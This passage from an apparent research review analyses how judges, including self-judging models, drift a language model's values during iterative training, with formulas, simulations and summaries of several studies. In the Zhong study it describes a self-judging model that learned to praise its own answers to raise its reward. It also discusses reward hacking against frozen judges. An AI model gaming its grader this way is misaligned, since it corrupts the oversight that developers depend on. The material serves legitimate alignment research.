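The selection factor is the number of standard deviations by which the kept answers would exceed the average if the judge ranked them perfectly by the value. For six random draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.267 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest 0.642, so keeping both gives a factor of (1.267 + 0.642) / 2 = 0.95. This figure uses the standard deviation of the whole distribution, but spread is calculated from the six answers in the pool, which tend to vary slightly less. Using the pool's own standard deviation, the factor is 1.00 if the variance is divided by five and 1.10 if it is divided by six. The researcher could drop the factor because keeping two out of six answers happens to put it close to 1.

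Other designs require putting the factor back into the formula. It is 1.27 when only the best of six answers is kept, 0.70 when the best three are kept, and 0.25 when the best five are kept. A developer who kept the best three but left the factor out would overestimate the push by more than 40 per cent.

Gambling answers aren't normally distributed either, since each one takes the gamble or doesn't. The table shows the results for a single pool when the judge always prefers the gamble, with ties broken at random and the variance divided by six.

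| Gambling answers in the pool | Pool mean | Spread | Mean of the two kept | Selection factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The factor is largest when exactly two answers gamble, because the judge can fill both places with them and exclude every cautious answer. With five gambling answers, the judge can do little to increase their share. These differences partly cancel out across a mixture of pools, so a factor of 1 is a fair approximation, but it tends to overstate the push when a value is already close to the end the judge prefers.

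### What the forecast borrows from breeding

Animal and plant breeders have long used a formula of this kind. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S,

where S, the selection differential, is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. The heritability h² is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. If a population averages 30, the chosen parents average 37 and the heritability is 0.3, the offspring should average 32.1. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* also gives a more general form, in which the response equals selection intensity times accuracy times usable variation. The selection factor, agreement and spread correspond to these three terms.

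The rule that the next value equals the mean of the kept answers assumes a heritability of 1, meaning that the model inherits everything the judge selected and shows it on questions it never trained on. With a heritability of 0.5, the value in the worked example would move from 0.40 to 0.475 instead of 0.55.

Breeders also have to correct for parents that leave different numbers of offspring. In the chapter's example, the best of the five chosen parents has one offspring and the two lowest have five each. Weighting the parents by their offspring reduces the expected gain from 2.1 to 1.41. Answer length can have a similar effect in fine-tuning. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words, so a long answer carries more weight than a short one in the usual objective. If the kept gambling answers were brief and the kept cautious answers were several paragraphs long, training could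 make the model more cautious than the simple mean of the kept answers.

The comparison also suggests why forecasts should get worse with time. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, breeders can predict the response to one generation of selection reasonably well, but predicting several generations is much harder because selection changes the variation it works on. The problem is especially severe with clones. Clones pass on their whole genome, so the first response is at least as large as in a sexually reproducing population, but selection soon uses up the differences between them, and only mutation can create new ones. Similarly, a model that imitates its own kept answers gets new variety from random sampling, which produces less variety as the answers converge.

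### How well the forecasts did

The rule that a model's next value equals the mean value of the answers the judge kept was off by an average of 0.081 over 340 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. The rule has no constants to fit, so tuning can't explain its advantage. Because it needs to know which answers the judge kept, it tests the training step. The models roughly matched the kept answers even on held-out prompts. The formulas of Shapira and colleagues make no prediction for those prompts because they treat each prompt separately.

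Some of the 0.081 error must be measurement noise that no rule could remove, because the researcher estimated each value from a limited number of sampled answers. For instance, if a model gambles half the time, an estimate from 50 independent answers has a standard error of 0.07.

In 367 rounds with recorded judge scores, spread times agreement reconstructed the difference between the kept answers and the pool fairly well, accounting for about 80 per cent of its variation (R² = 0.80). A strong relation was almost guaranteed, because agreement is calculated from the same judge scores that determined which answers were kept. The result does show that the shortcuts (a selection factor of 1, and averages over many prompts) reduced accuracy only a little.

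Forecasting whole runs is a harder test because it uses only what was known in the first round. The researcher measured spread, agreement and the composition of the pool in that round, held them fixed and applied the rule repeatedly. The predicted final value was off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

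With the same judge, a value can rise to its maximum or settle below it, depending on where the candidates in the pool come from. Suppose the judge moves the value 0.15 above the pool mean in every round. If the model supplies all the candidates, a value of 0.40 would go to 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and then 1.00, the maximum. But if half the candidates always come from a second model that gambles 20 per cent of the time, the first pool mean is only 0.30 and the next value is 0.45. The value then rises slowly towards 0.50 and levels off, because at that point the second model's answers lower the pool mean by 0.15, exactly as much as the judge adds.

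In the actual runs, most of the movement came early. The error from assuming no change was 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four, so on average the runs covered nearly three quarters of their distance from the starting value in the first round. This also explains why the one-round rule beat its baseline by less than the whole-run forecast did. The rule's 340 rounds included later ones with little movement, where a forecast of no change is hard to beat.

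Predicting no change is also an easy baseline to beat over a whole run, because these values moved so far. A harder baseline would use only the sign of the first-round agreement and predict that each run reaches the corresponding end of the scale. If that did nearly as well, most of the predictive accuracy would come from the agreement's sign, and the exact product would matter much less.

### Adding noise

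A single predicted path doesn't show how irregular the runs were, so the researcher built a version of the predictive model with random errors at three points. The measured value differs from the true one because of limited sampling, the judge's picks scatter around the product of spread and agreement, and training brings the value close to the mean of the kept answers but not exactly to it. The researcher set the size of each error from the discrepancies in the real runs.

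The simulated runs behaved much like the real ones. Their round-to-round changes added up to 0.709, against 0.648 in the real runs, and they changed direction 1.22 times per run, against 1.20. The standard deviation of their final values was 0.387, against 0.370. The maximum on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.5, when half the runs finish at each end, so the real runs finished very far apart.

The simulation also gave each run an 80 per cent band, a range that should contain the final value four times out of five. The bands contained 89 per cent of the final values, so they were somewhat too wide. For anyone who wants warning of an unwelcome change, that is safer than bands that are too narrow. Because the noise levels came from the observed runs, this agreement mainly checks that the three sources of error are enough to explain the scatter. New models or new values could need different noise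 levels.

### Changing the pool and changing the judge

If spread and agreement control the movement, changing either one should change the outcome. The researcher tried each intervention once.

In the first, a value had stopped moving because the model's answers had become too similar for the judge's preference to have any effect. The researcher added more varied answers from the base model, and the value began to move in the direction of the judge's agreement. A value that isn't moving can therefore still move a lot under the same judge once the answers vary. Someone who added outside answers only to make a model's writing more varied might shift a value by accident.

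The second intervention is the clearest evidence that the judge can set the direction. One run had climbed near the top of the value scale under the base-model judge. The researcher then replaced that judge with the min-risk oracle, which fixed the agreement at −1, and the run reversed direction.

Risk-taking also climbed before the swap, even though the base model, which was then the judge, had never been through the fine-tuning that installed the value. Many gambles are good bets. For example, a coin flip for 120 dollars is worth 60 on average, which is more than a sure 50. A judge that favours correct calculation could therefore prefer the answer that takes the flip, without favouring risk for its own sake. That would be trait hitchhiking, which Soubki and colleagues observed when a trait spread because it accompanied whatever earned the reward.

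A calculation shows how a reversal can happen from such a high starting point. Suppose a model gambles 95 per cent of the time on every prompt and learns the kept answers perfectly. About 74 per cent of its pools contain no cautious answer for the oracle to keep. Another 23 per cent contain exactly one, which the oracle keeps along with a gambling answer. The kept mean is 0.85. The formula gives the same result, because the average spread within the pools is about 0.10 and the agreement is −1. In the following rounds the value falls to 0.58, then 0.12, then almost to zero. The decline speeds up as cautious answers become common enough to fill both kept places.

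With a starting value of exactly 1.00, the same oracle would have no effect. Changing the judge therefore requires some variety in the answers to have an effect, and adding variety won't shift a value unless the judge's selections depend on that value.

The oracle, however, reads the target value directly and scores answers on nothing else, while a language model told to prefer caution will also respond to tone, length and argument. The language model's agreement would therefore be weaker than −1 and could change as the answers changed. Each intervention was also run only once, which is not enough to tell how often either would work.

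### When the same judge leads both ways

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run. Agreement depends on both the judge and the answers it compares, and each round of training changes those answers. In one set of runs that differed only by random seed, which sets the chance elements of a run, agreement changed enough to send the value up in some runs and down in others. A forecast that keeps agreement fixed at its first-round level can't account for this.

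Part of the difficulty arises when agreement starts close to zero. A correlation calculated from six answers has a standard error of about 0.45 if the true correlation is zero. Averaging over 40 prompts reduces that to 0.07, so a true agreement of 0.03 could easily appear negative. Better measurement in the first round would not solve the problem if the agreement later changed sign.

This could happen even with a frozen judge, for example one that scores answers higher for showing a calculation and ignores their attitude to risk. At first, gambling and cautious answers show calculations equally often, so the agreement is zero. In one run, the kept answers happen to include a few more carefully calculated gambles, and the model learns to show the arithmetic when it gambles and skip it when it doesn't. If two of the three gambling answers in a pool now show a calculation and only one of the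 three cautious answers does, the agreement is +0.33. In another run, the kept answers happen to include more careful calculations in support of the sure thing, and the agreement becomes −0.33. From then on, selection pushes the two runs consistently in opposite directions.

This result is consistent with the claim that the judge's preference determines the direction only if "preference" means agreement with the value in the current pool. A description of what the judge prefers, or a test of it on a fixed set of answers, may not show which way a particular run will go. Measuring agreement again in each round would detect a reversal soon after it began. The judge already scores the candidates, so the extra work is scoring each one for the target value, which is easy for a choice between two bets and harder for something like honesty.

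All of these runs were short, used small models and updated them by fine-tuning on a few selected answers. The researcher lists DPO, reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, and constitutional feedback among the comparisons still to make. DPO also trains on the rejected answers, which are used in the forecast only to calculate the pool mean, so the rule that the next value equals the kept mean may not hold for DPO.

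## A frozen judge or a judge that changes with the model

A frozen judge's agreement with a value can still change as the answers change. When a model judges its own answers, every round of training also changes the judge's weights. A developer can let the judge change with the model, freeze it, or update it more slowly than the model.

### The feedback in a self-judge

Suppose a model gambles in 55 per cent of its answers (p = 0.55) and, when it acts as judge, gives gambling answers a larger bonus the more often it gambles itself. For simplicity, let the bonus equal the log-odds of gambling, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.20 at 55 per cent. With β = 1, the exponential reweighting adds the judge's bonus to the model's log-odds in every round.

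A judge frozen at the start adds 0.20 to the model's log-odds each round. A self-judge also adds 0.20 in the first round, but that brings the log-odds to 0.40, so it adds 0.40 in the second round and 0.80 in the third. If the developer updates the judge every third round, it adds 0.20 in each of the first three rounds and 0.80 in each of the next three.

| After round | Frozen judge | Judge updated every third round | Self-judge |
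|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

If the model started at 0.45, the three columns would end at 0.20, 0.04 and 0.00. All three judges move the value in the same direction, and the self-judge moves it fastest because each shift in the model strengthens the preference that caused it. The value still changes under a frozen judge because even a slight constant preference compounds.

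The calculation assumes that a model's verdicts follow its habits. A model might gamble often and still rate cautious answers higher. If its verdicts favored gambles less as it gambled more, a self-judge would slow the drift or even reverse it. Comparing each checkpoint's verdicts on the same set of answers would show whether this happens, but research on changing judges has rarely done this for a value. Most of that research measures answer quality, so it is better evidence of how judges change than of where a model's values end up.

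### Self-rewarding language models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known training loop in which a model judges its own answers. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, wanted to remove a limit they saw in ordinary training from human feedback, where the reward model stays frozen, so it can't improve with the model it trains.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each one out of five on relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the grades varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three for each answer. They used the answers with the highest and lowest averages as a DPO pair, and dropped the prompt if the two were tied.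 The updated model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

The first of the paper's three iterations was the initial fine-tuning, so the model trained on its own verdicts only twice. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94 per cent before those two rounds to 15.38 per cent after the first and 20.44 per cent after the second. It also became a slightly better judge. The share of answer pairs that it ranked in the same order as people did rose from 78.7 to 80.4 and then 81.7 per cent, although the new training data contained almost nothing that resembled grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that its grading improved along with its general ability to follow instructions, because grading is a form of instruction following.

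An average over all kinds of answers can rise while the judge's preference on a particular value shifts in either direction. The only trait Yuan and colleagues tracked outside the grading criteria was length, which rose from an average of 1,092 to 2,552. They call their results preliminary and list the growth in length, possible reward hacking and safety evaluation among the topics for further study.

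Later methods train the judging as well as the answering. In Meta-Rewarding, the same model also acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own verdicts, and the better verdicts become training data. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), this method agreed better with GPT-4 and human evaluators than plain self-rewarding did, and it picked the shorter answer when scores were close, but its gains slowed in later rounds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many of these systems still depend on people for their initial labelled examples, prompts or grading format.

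### Bias that builds up, and bias that was there already

The results were less encouraging with smaller models. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran plain self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds of 4,000 prompts each. They report two win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, the second corrected for length because the GPT-4 model that picks the winner tends to favour longer answers.

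| After round | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.14 | 23.52 | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.09 | 26.74 | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.20 | 24.82 | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.44 | 24.01 | 2,871 |

The uncorrected win rate rose in every round, but the corrected rate peaked at 26.74 per cent after the first round and fell to 24.01 per cent by the third, barely above where it began. Meanwhile, the answers nearly doubled in length.

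A frozen judge with a constant bias toward length would also have produced longer answers every round, so the growth in length doesn't show that the judge's bias grew stronger as the model changed. On the weaker Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues compared the self-judge with a frozen reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data. Answers grew by 24 per cent under the self-judge and by 37 per cent under the reward model. The corrected win rate went from 10.65 to 10.74 per cent with the self-judge and from 10.18 to 15.91 per cent with the reward model. The reward model was also a much better judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, but it does show that answers can get longer even when the judge's bias stays the same.

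The self-judge's main weakness here may have been that it could hardly tell better answers from worse ones. On the parts of a standard test where it gave a clear preference, it was right about 50 per cent of the time for Mistral-7B and 60 per cent for the Instruct version. Zhou and colleagues also compared its verdicts with DPO's implicit reward, a second measure of the model's preferences. This reward is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the current model and its probability under a reference model. For Mistral-7B, the two measures disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance.

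Their remedy trains the two readings to agree and uses a pair for DPO only when they do. Together with several other changes, including a length penalty, it raised the corrected win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 22.06 to 35.02 per cent. For values, agreement offers limited protection, because if both readings favour risk, every pair in which the gamble wins will pass the filter.

The feedback is even tighter when a self-judge scores answers by the implicit reward. Training on an answer raises the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model, and that ratio is the score it will get next time. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, used this score for models of about 7 billion parameters, which they found too weak to grade answers when prompted to. Under plain self-rewarding, Llama-2's average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning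 fell from 49.35 to 48.00 and then 40.08. The stronger Llama-3 barely changed, going from 80.24 to 80.99 and then 80.71.

The researchers suspect that errors in the rewards accumulate, since the model trains with full confidence on choices between answers of nearly equal quality. Their method, CREAM, treats the previous round's model as a second opinion. Both models rank the same five answers, which form ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on seven pairs and disagree on three, Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement, is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. CREAM turns the average τ across all prompts into a consistency rate C = (τ + 1) / 2, here 0.7, and trains on

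loss = −C · log σ(m) − (1 − C) · log σ(−m),

where m is the DPO margin between the chosen and rejected answers. Ordinary DPO has C = 1, so its loss keeps falling as m grows. With C = 0.7 the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.7, at m = 0.85, and going further makes it worse. The initial push is also weaker by a factor of 2C − 1, or 0.4. If the two models ranked answers independently of each other, C would be 0.5 and the model would learn nothing. With CREAM, Llama-2 finished at 50.51 and Llama-3 at 83.37.

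Under plain self-rewarding, the rank measurements also suggest an unstable judge more than a bias that builds up. τ between successive versions of Llama-3 was −0.22 and then −0.08, whereas a judge whose overall preferences grew steadily stronger would rank answers much as it had before. One narrow preference could still persist despite this instability. CREAM suppresses the instability but would not remove a steady bias, because the previous model would share it and C would be high.

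### Past and future versions of the model

A self-judge can also be left with little difference between the answers it compares. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that as Llama3.1-8B trained on its own verdicts, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. Both answers in each pair came from the same improving model, so the rejected ones improved too. The researchers prove that the DPO update vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge, which is the same problem as a candidate pool with no spread.

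Their solution takes answers from different points in training. For each prompt, the current model and the original model write seven answers each, and the current model grades all fourteen. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen, which often comes from the original model, becomes the rejected one. The researchers train a temporary copy on these pairs. This "future" model writes seven more answers, and the best of them replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

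Llama3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.44 per cent after two rounds of this method, against 19.69 per cent after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation. Most of the gain came from using the original model's answers, since a version that used them without a future model reached 29.06 per cent in four rounds.

The past and future models only write answers, and the current model still judges them all, so the method increases the spread but leaves the feedback in place. It could also strengthen a drift that has no effect on the judge's choices. Suppose a model gambled in 30 per cent of its answers at the start and now gambles in 60 per cent. If the judge ignores risk and picks the newer answers because they are better written, about 60 per cent of the chosen answers will gamble, compared with 30 per cent of the rejected ones, and DPO will teach the model to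 gamble more. This would be trait hitchhiking with the model's own earlier answers as the comparison, and the paper's benchmarks of quality and ability would not detect it.

The researchers also replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate model made for judging. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the self-judge and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, with both the ordinary and the temporal method. As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, a capable outside judge worked better than a judge that changed with the model.

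### A simulation of all three arrangements

Comparisons between language models seldom change only the judge's schedule. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) changes only that, in a setting small enough to calculate completely. An answer is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 4,096 possible answers, each with a fixed true quality. One small neural network produces the sequences and another judges them. The judge is first trained so that its scores partly correlate with true quality. Because Sarr could evaluate every sequence, the results contain no sampling noise.

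| Judge | Final quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Updated every round | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Updated once per ten model updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slower updates plus correction from a few true scores | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continuously corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

With a judge updated every round, quality rose once and then barely improved. The model soon produced nearly the same sequence every time, and the judge's alignment (the rank correlation between its scores and true quality) fell. Yet the judge's scores kept rising, so the loop's own records would have shown continuous improvement.

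Freezing the judge kept its alignment high but raised final quality by only 0.016. A fixed judge that is accurate overall can still be wrong about the sequences it scores highest, and a model that trains against it for long enough will end up producing those sequences. The slower judge finished with lower alignment than the frozen one but much higher quality, which Sarr attributes to a longer period of exploration before the model settled on one output. The result also shows the limits of measuring alignment as a correlation over all 4,096 sequences, since the model by then produces only a few of them. Agreement within the current candidate pool, which predicted risk-taking, might have tracked the results better.

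For the slower and corrected judges, Sarr tried several settings and reported the best, which slightly inflates their results. One of the five ordinary runs got stuck at a much lower quality than the rest. Averaging several judges fixed that run and raised mean quality to 1.747 without improving the best result, so part of any gain in the table could come from avoiding one bad start.

The hidden score in the simulation could represent caution or honesty instead of quality, and the same numbers would then describe a judge whose scores gradually stop tracking the value it was meant to promote. But a network choosing among four-symbol sequences has no general dispositions to carry from one question to another, so the simulation can only suggest what to look for in a language model.

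### Sharing weights with the judge

A language model often uses the same weights to write answers and to judge them, so training it on one task can disturb the other. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with a single adapter. In one condition, the model learned only by GRPO, with rewards from unit tests (small programs that check the code). In the other, the same adapter also learned to choose the better of two programs and to repair failed programs.

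After five rounds, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.0024 with GRPO alone and 0.0822 with the extra training, about 34 times as much. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that neither model trained on, the GRPO-only model solved 79.63 per cent at the first attempt, the same as the original model, and the model with extra training solved 77.07 per cent. That difference is about four problems, from one run of each condition, so it could easily be chance. The gap in KL divergence is far larger, but the second condition also included more training steps, and the researchers didn't run a control with the same number.

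Unit tests decided what counted as success in this study, so the model's verdicts never influenced its reward. The experiment therefore tests whether training one skill interferes with another, not whether a judge reinforces its own preferences. Most of the extra training was also on repair, which was weighted twenty times as heavily as choosing between programs. Still, the result suggests a risk in training a self-judge to judge better, because that training may also change how the model answers. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest separate adapters for the two roles, which would also let a developer freeze or update the judge independently.

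*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used a separate judge from the start, and the judge improved. One model, the Challenger, writes tasks that are hard to answer well, and a second, the Solver, answers them. The judge is a reward model with its own weights. It stays frozen while the other two train, then gets a short update.

The judge trains on pairs of answers that are labelled without using its own scores. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer is preferred to the Challenger's attempt at the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, the Solver answers a task in one go and also in parts, the Challenger combines the parts, and the combined answer is labelled as better. The researchers checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8, which preferred the Solver's answer 87.9 per cent of the time at first and about 66 per cent later. It preferred the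 combined answer only 21.1 per cent of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong by its standard, but the figure later rose to between 70 and 80 per cent.

Over ten rounds, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, rose from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent. Most of the gain came on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, where accuracy rose from 85.08 to 89.85 per cent. So this judge became less biased towards elaborate style, whereas in the Mistral experiments training on the judge's verdicts steadily produced longer answers. On the safety questions, which are the closest the study comes to measuring values, accuracy started at 98.69 per cent and hardly changed.

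When the researchers froze the judge, the system kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing at 16.37 instead of 20.81 on open-ended tasks and at 52.72 instead of 54.38 on tasks with checkable answers. Chu and colleagues explain that the Solver had become so good that the frozen judge could no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones. *RecurSE* (2026) found a similar plateau when training a model to grade by rubric. With a frozen copy of the base model checking its work, the grader stalled at 62.7 per cent on a hard test. It reached 73.1 per cent with a fixed outside checker of 27 billion parameters, so the stall was partly due to the weakness of the frozen checker. But across the whole set of tests, the grader still did worse with the larger checker than with one that trained alongside it.

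J-Zero doesn't use the judge's scores to label the judge's own training data, but the judge's values can still affect those labels through the Solver. Suppose the judge slightly favours bold answers. The Solver trains on the judge's scores and becomes bolder than the Challenger. The next set of pairs labels the Solver's answers as better, so training on them makes the judge favour bold answers over cautious ones even more. This can happen even if the labels are correct about which answer is better overall. Measuring the judge's preference on a fixed set of bold and cautious answers after every round would show whether it does.

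### What the convergence guarantee guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, repeated rounds of self-rewarding make a model stable even if it starts out unsure of its answers. They score each answer by the log-probability that the model gives it. They don't use a judge prompt, so the theorem doesn't cover the grading scheme of Yuan and colleagues.

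With this score the exponential reweighting becomes very simple. Using β for optimisation pressure as before, the factor e^(βr) is the old probability raised to the power β, so

p_new(y) = p_old(y)^(1+β) / Z.

Each round shifts probability toward the answers that were already most probable. For example, a model might have one wording that recommends the sure 50 dollars, with probability 0.40, and six that recommend the coin flip, with probability 0.10 each, so it gambles 60 per cent of the time. At β = 1, every round squares these probabilities and rescales them. The share of gambling answers falls to 27 per cent after one round, 2 per cent after two and almost nothing after three. The model converges on caution because its most probable single answer is cautious, even though most of its answers initially favoured gambling. If the probabilities were swapped, with one wording for the coin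 flip and six for the sure 50 dollars, the model would converge on gambling.

The theorem is about this kind of concentration. It limits how often the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, whichever answer is the favourite. Fu and colleagues write that the target of the early rounds is internal consistency, not any true preference outside the model. The only thing convergence implies about the resulting values, therefore, is that they depend on where the model started.

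The proof assumes that the set of models available to training includes the ideal solution, and that on every prompt the favourite answer leads the runner-up by some minimum ratio. It also assumes a minimum confidence c, meaning that in every round, including the start, the favourite answer to every prompt has a probability of at least c. With n training examples per round, the limit after T rounds is roughly

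(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

where γ is the log of the minimum lead and κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the favourite answer's initial probability. The second term in the brackets shrinks quickly as rounds go by, and the researchers take this as proof that the loop overcomes a poor start. But if every favourite has a probability of at least c from the beginning, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is then never larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the limit. The assumption has already excluded most of the poor starts that the theorem is supposed to overcome.

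For long answers the limit is also very loose. If a model gives each word of a 200-word answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small and γδ equal to 1, n must exceed a billion before the limit on the probability falls below 1 and rules anything out. The guarantee is more informative about short answers, such as a choice between two bets.

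### The first checkpoint as permanent judge

One proposal tries to protect the model's values by saving a copy of the model before reinforcement learning begins and keeping that copy permanently as the judge. The copy reviews each attempt the model makes at a task and can veto it, and training uses only the approved attempts. Because the copy never changes, it can't drift along with the model. Supporters argue that current models have reasonably good values before this stage and that reinforcement learning on imperfect rewards could corrupt them.

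A veto can still change traits it isn't meant to affect. Each round of selection multiplies the odds of a trait by the approval rate for answers that have it, divided by the approval rate for answers that don't. If the judge approves 95 per cent of bold answers and 99 per cent of cautious ones, the odds of boldness fall by 4 per cent a round. A model that starts out bold half the time would be bold 30 per cent of the time after 20 rounds, even if no single verdict looked unreasonable. The task reward also affects which traits spread, and the veto doesn't prevent drift among the answers it approves.

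The proposal depends on the first checkpoint having good values, since freezing it also preserves its faults. A fixed judge is also a fixed target for reward hacking. This risk is greater for language models than for delivery robots, because language models have more ways to persuade the judge through writing. Sarr's frozen judge, which had high alignment but a poor final result, shows a mild version of the problem. Ability might suffer too, as it did when J-Zero's judge stayed frozen, although a judge that can no longer rank two excellent essays may still recognise a reckless bet. Running a second large model over every attempt would also take a lot of compute.

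A harder objection is that the trained model will learn things its judge doesn't know. Suppose a delivery robot has learned that a certain kind of box on the road usually has a person inside. The old judge doesn't know this, so it approves when the robot hits a box, and training reinforces the behaviour. Supporters suggest keeping several checkpoints from different stages and having people investigate whenever the checkpoints disagree. This would catch the box case only if a later checkpoint knew what was in the box and still objected to hitting people.

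Another suggestion is to train the saved copy to predict what happens in the new environment, so that it learns the same facts without being rewarded for acting on them. The judge would then no longer be frozen, and its developers would have to check that learning to predict reckless behaviour hadn't made the judge more tolerant of that behaviour.

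## What the judge is told: from no criteria to written principles

A frozen judge can still give different verdicts if a developer changes its instructions. Those instructions range from a request for a number with no criteria to a constitution many pages long. If their wording controlled the direction of value change, a developer could make a model more cautious or bolder by editing one sentence.

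### A score without criteria

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, gave the judge almost no guidance. Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, judged its own answers. After each answer, Zhong asked it for a reward from 0 to 9 and used that number as the answer's score in GRPO. Half of the runs used a plain grading question: "What reward would you give to your above response, from 0 to 9?" In the other half, Zhong told the model that it was in reinforcement learning and could use the chance to shape itself, then asked what reward it wanted.

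Most of the 2,400 training prompts were about the model itself, including questions on AI risk, welfare and introspection. The rest included moral dilemmas. Each of the 600 training steps used four prompts and 16 answers to each, so the model trained on 38,400 answers per run. Zhong repeated the training with 30 random seeds for each wording. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

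No two runs ended up quite alike. Some models claimed feelings much as a person would, and others professed bliss, love of the universe or loyalty to the Party. At least one produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. The untrained model also always denied being conscious, having feelings or suffering. After training, many checkpoints claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. Many of the trained models said yes to almost any question, which may have inflated these counts, so Zhong also plotted the results without the models that did this most.

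One model learned to praise its own work inside the answer, announcing a complete draft and "a full Band 10/10". Training rewarded the model's rating replies only for containing a valid number, so rating itself generously earned it no direct reward. But an answer earned more reward if it led the judge to give a higher score, and the judge had the same weights as the writer.

The initial ratings may explain why chance had so much influence. Before training, the model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies to the grading question, and 42 of those 71 were nines. When scores bunch near the top of the scale, GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain. If one answer out of 16 gets a 9 and the rest get 8, its advantage is 3.87, the same as if the others had all scored zero. An arbitrary 9 for a blissful answer could therefore strongly reinforce bliss, and a self-judge may then start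 giving high scores to what it has just learned to write. A control run with random scores would show how much of the variety depended on the model's ratings.

Runs with the same question wording still ended up far apart, so neither wording fixed the direction. One wording could still make some personas more common than the other did, but 30 runs per wording are only enough to detect a large difference. For example, if 7 of 30 models claimed feelings under one wording and 15 of 30 did under the other, chance often produces a gap almost that large. Zhong calls the work a toy project and didn't test most of its design choices separately.

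Loose instructions don't always make a model's behaviour vary like this. In *What am I, if not an AI?*, the training penalised two models for identifying themselves as language models but didn't specify what they should claim to be instead. Mistral 7B adopted the persona of a Catholic American woman in most runs. Llama 3.1 8B adopted a wider range of personas, mostly rural and working-class Americans. When the reward doesn't specify a direction, some starting models may move in a fairly consistent one, while for others it may depend mostly on the random seed.

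### What judges favour when nobody specifies

A judge given no criteria still favours some kinds of answers over others. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that judges respond to an answer's position, length and emotional tone. It also discusses self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models.

Self-preference varies greatly between models in both strength and sign. *UDA* (2025) tested several judges on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with the other judges' ratings. The self-ratings ranged from 38 per cent too low to 90 per cent too high. On the paper's own dataset, they ranged from 21 per cent too low to 56 per cent too high.

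In an ordinary self-training loop, every candidate comes from the model in training, so a bonus that the judge gives equally to all its own answers doesn't change which ones are kept. Self-preference matters more when the pool also contains answers from another model or an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the current model gambles in 60 per cent of its answers, an outside model gambles in 20 per cent, and each supplies half the pool, so that 40 per cent of the pool gambles. If the judge picks the current model's answers three times out of four, 50 per cent of the kept answers gamble. If it picks the outside model's answers three times out of four, 30 per cent do. The two biases move the rate of gambling in opposite directions, even though neither involves a preference about gambling.

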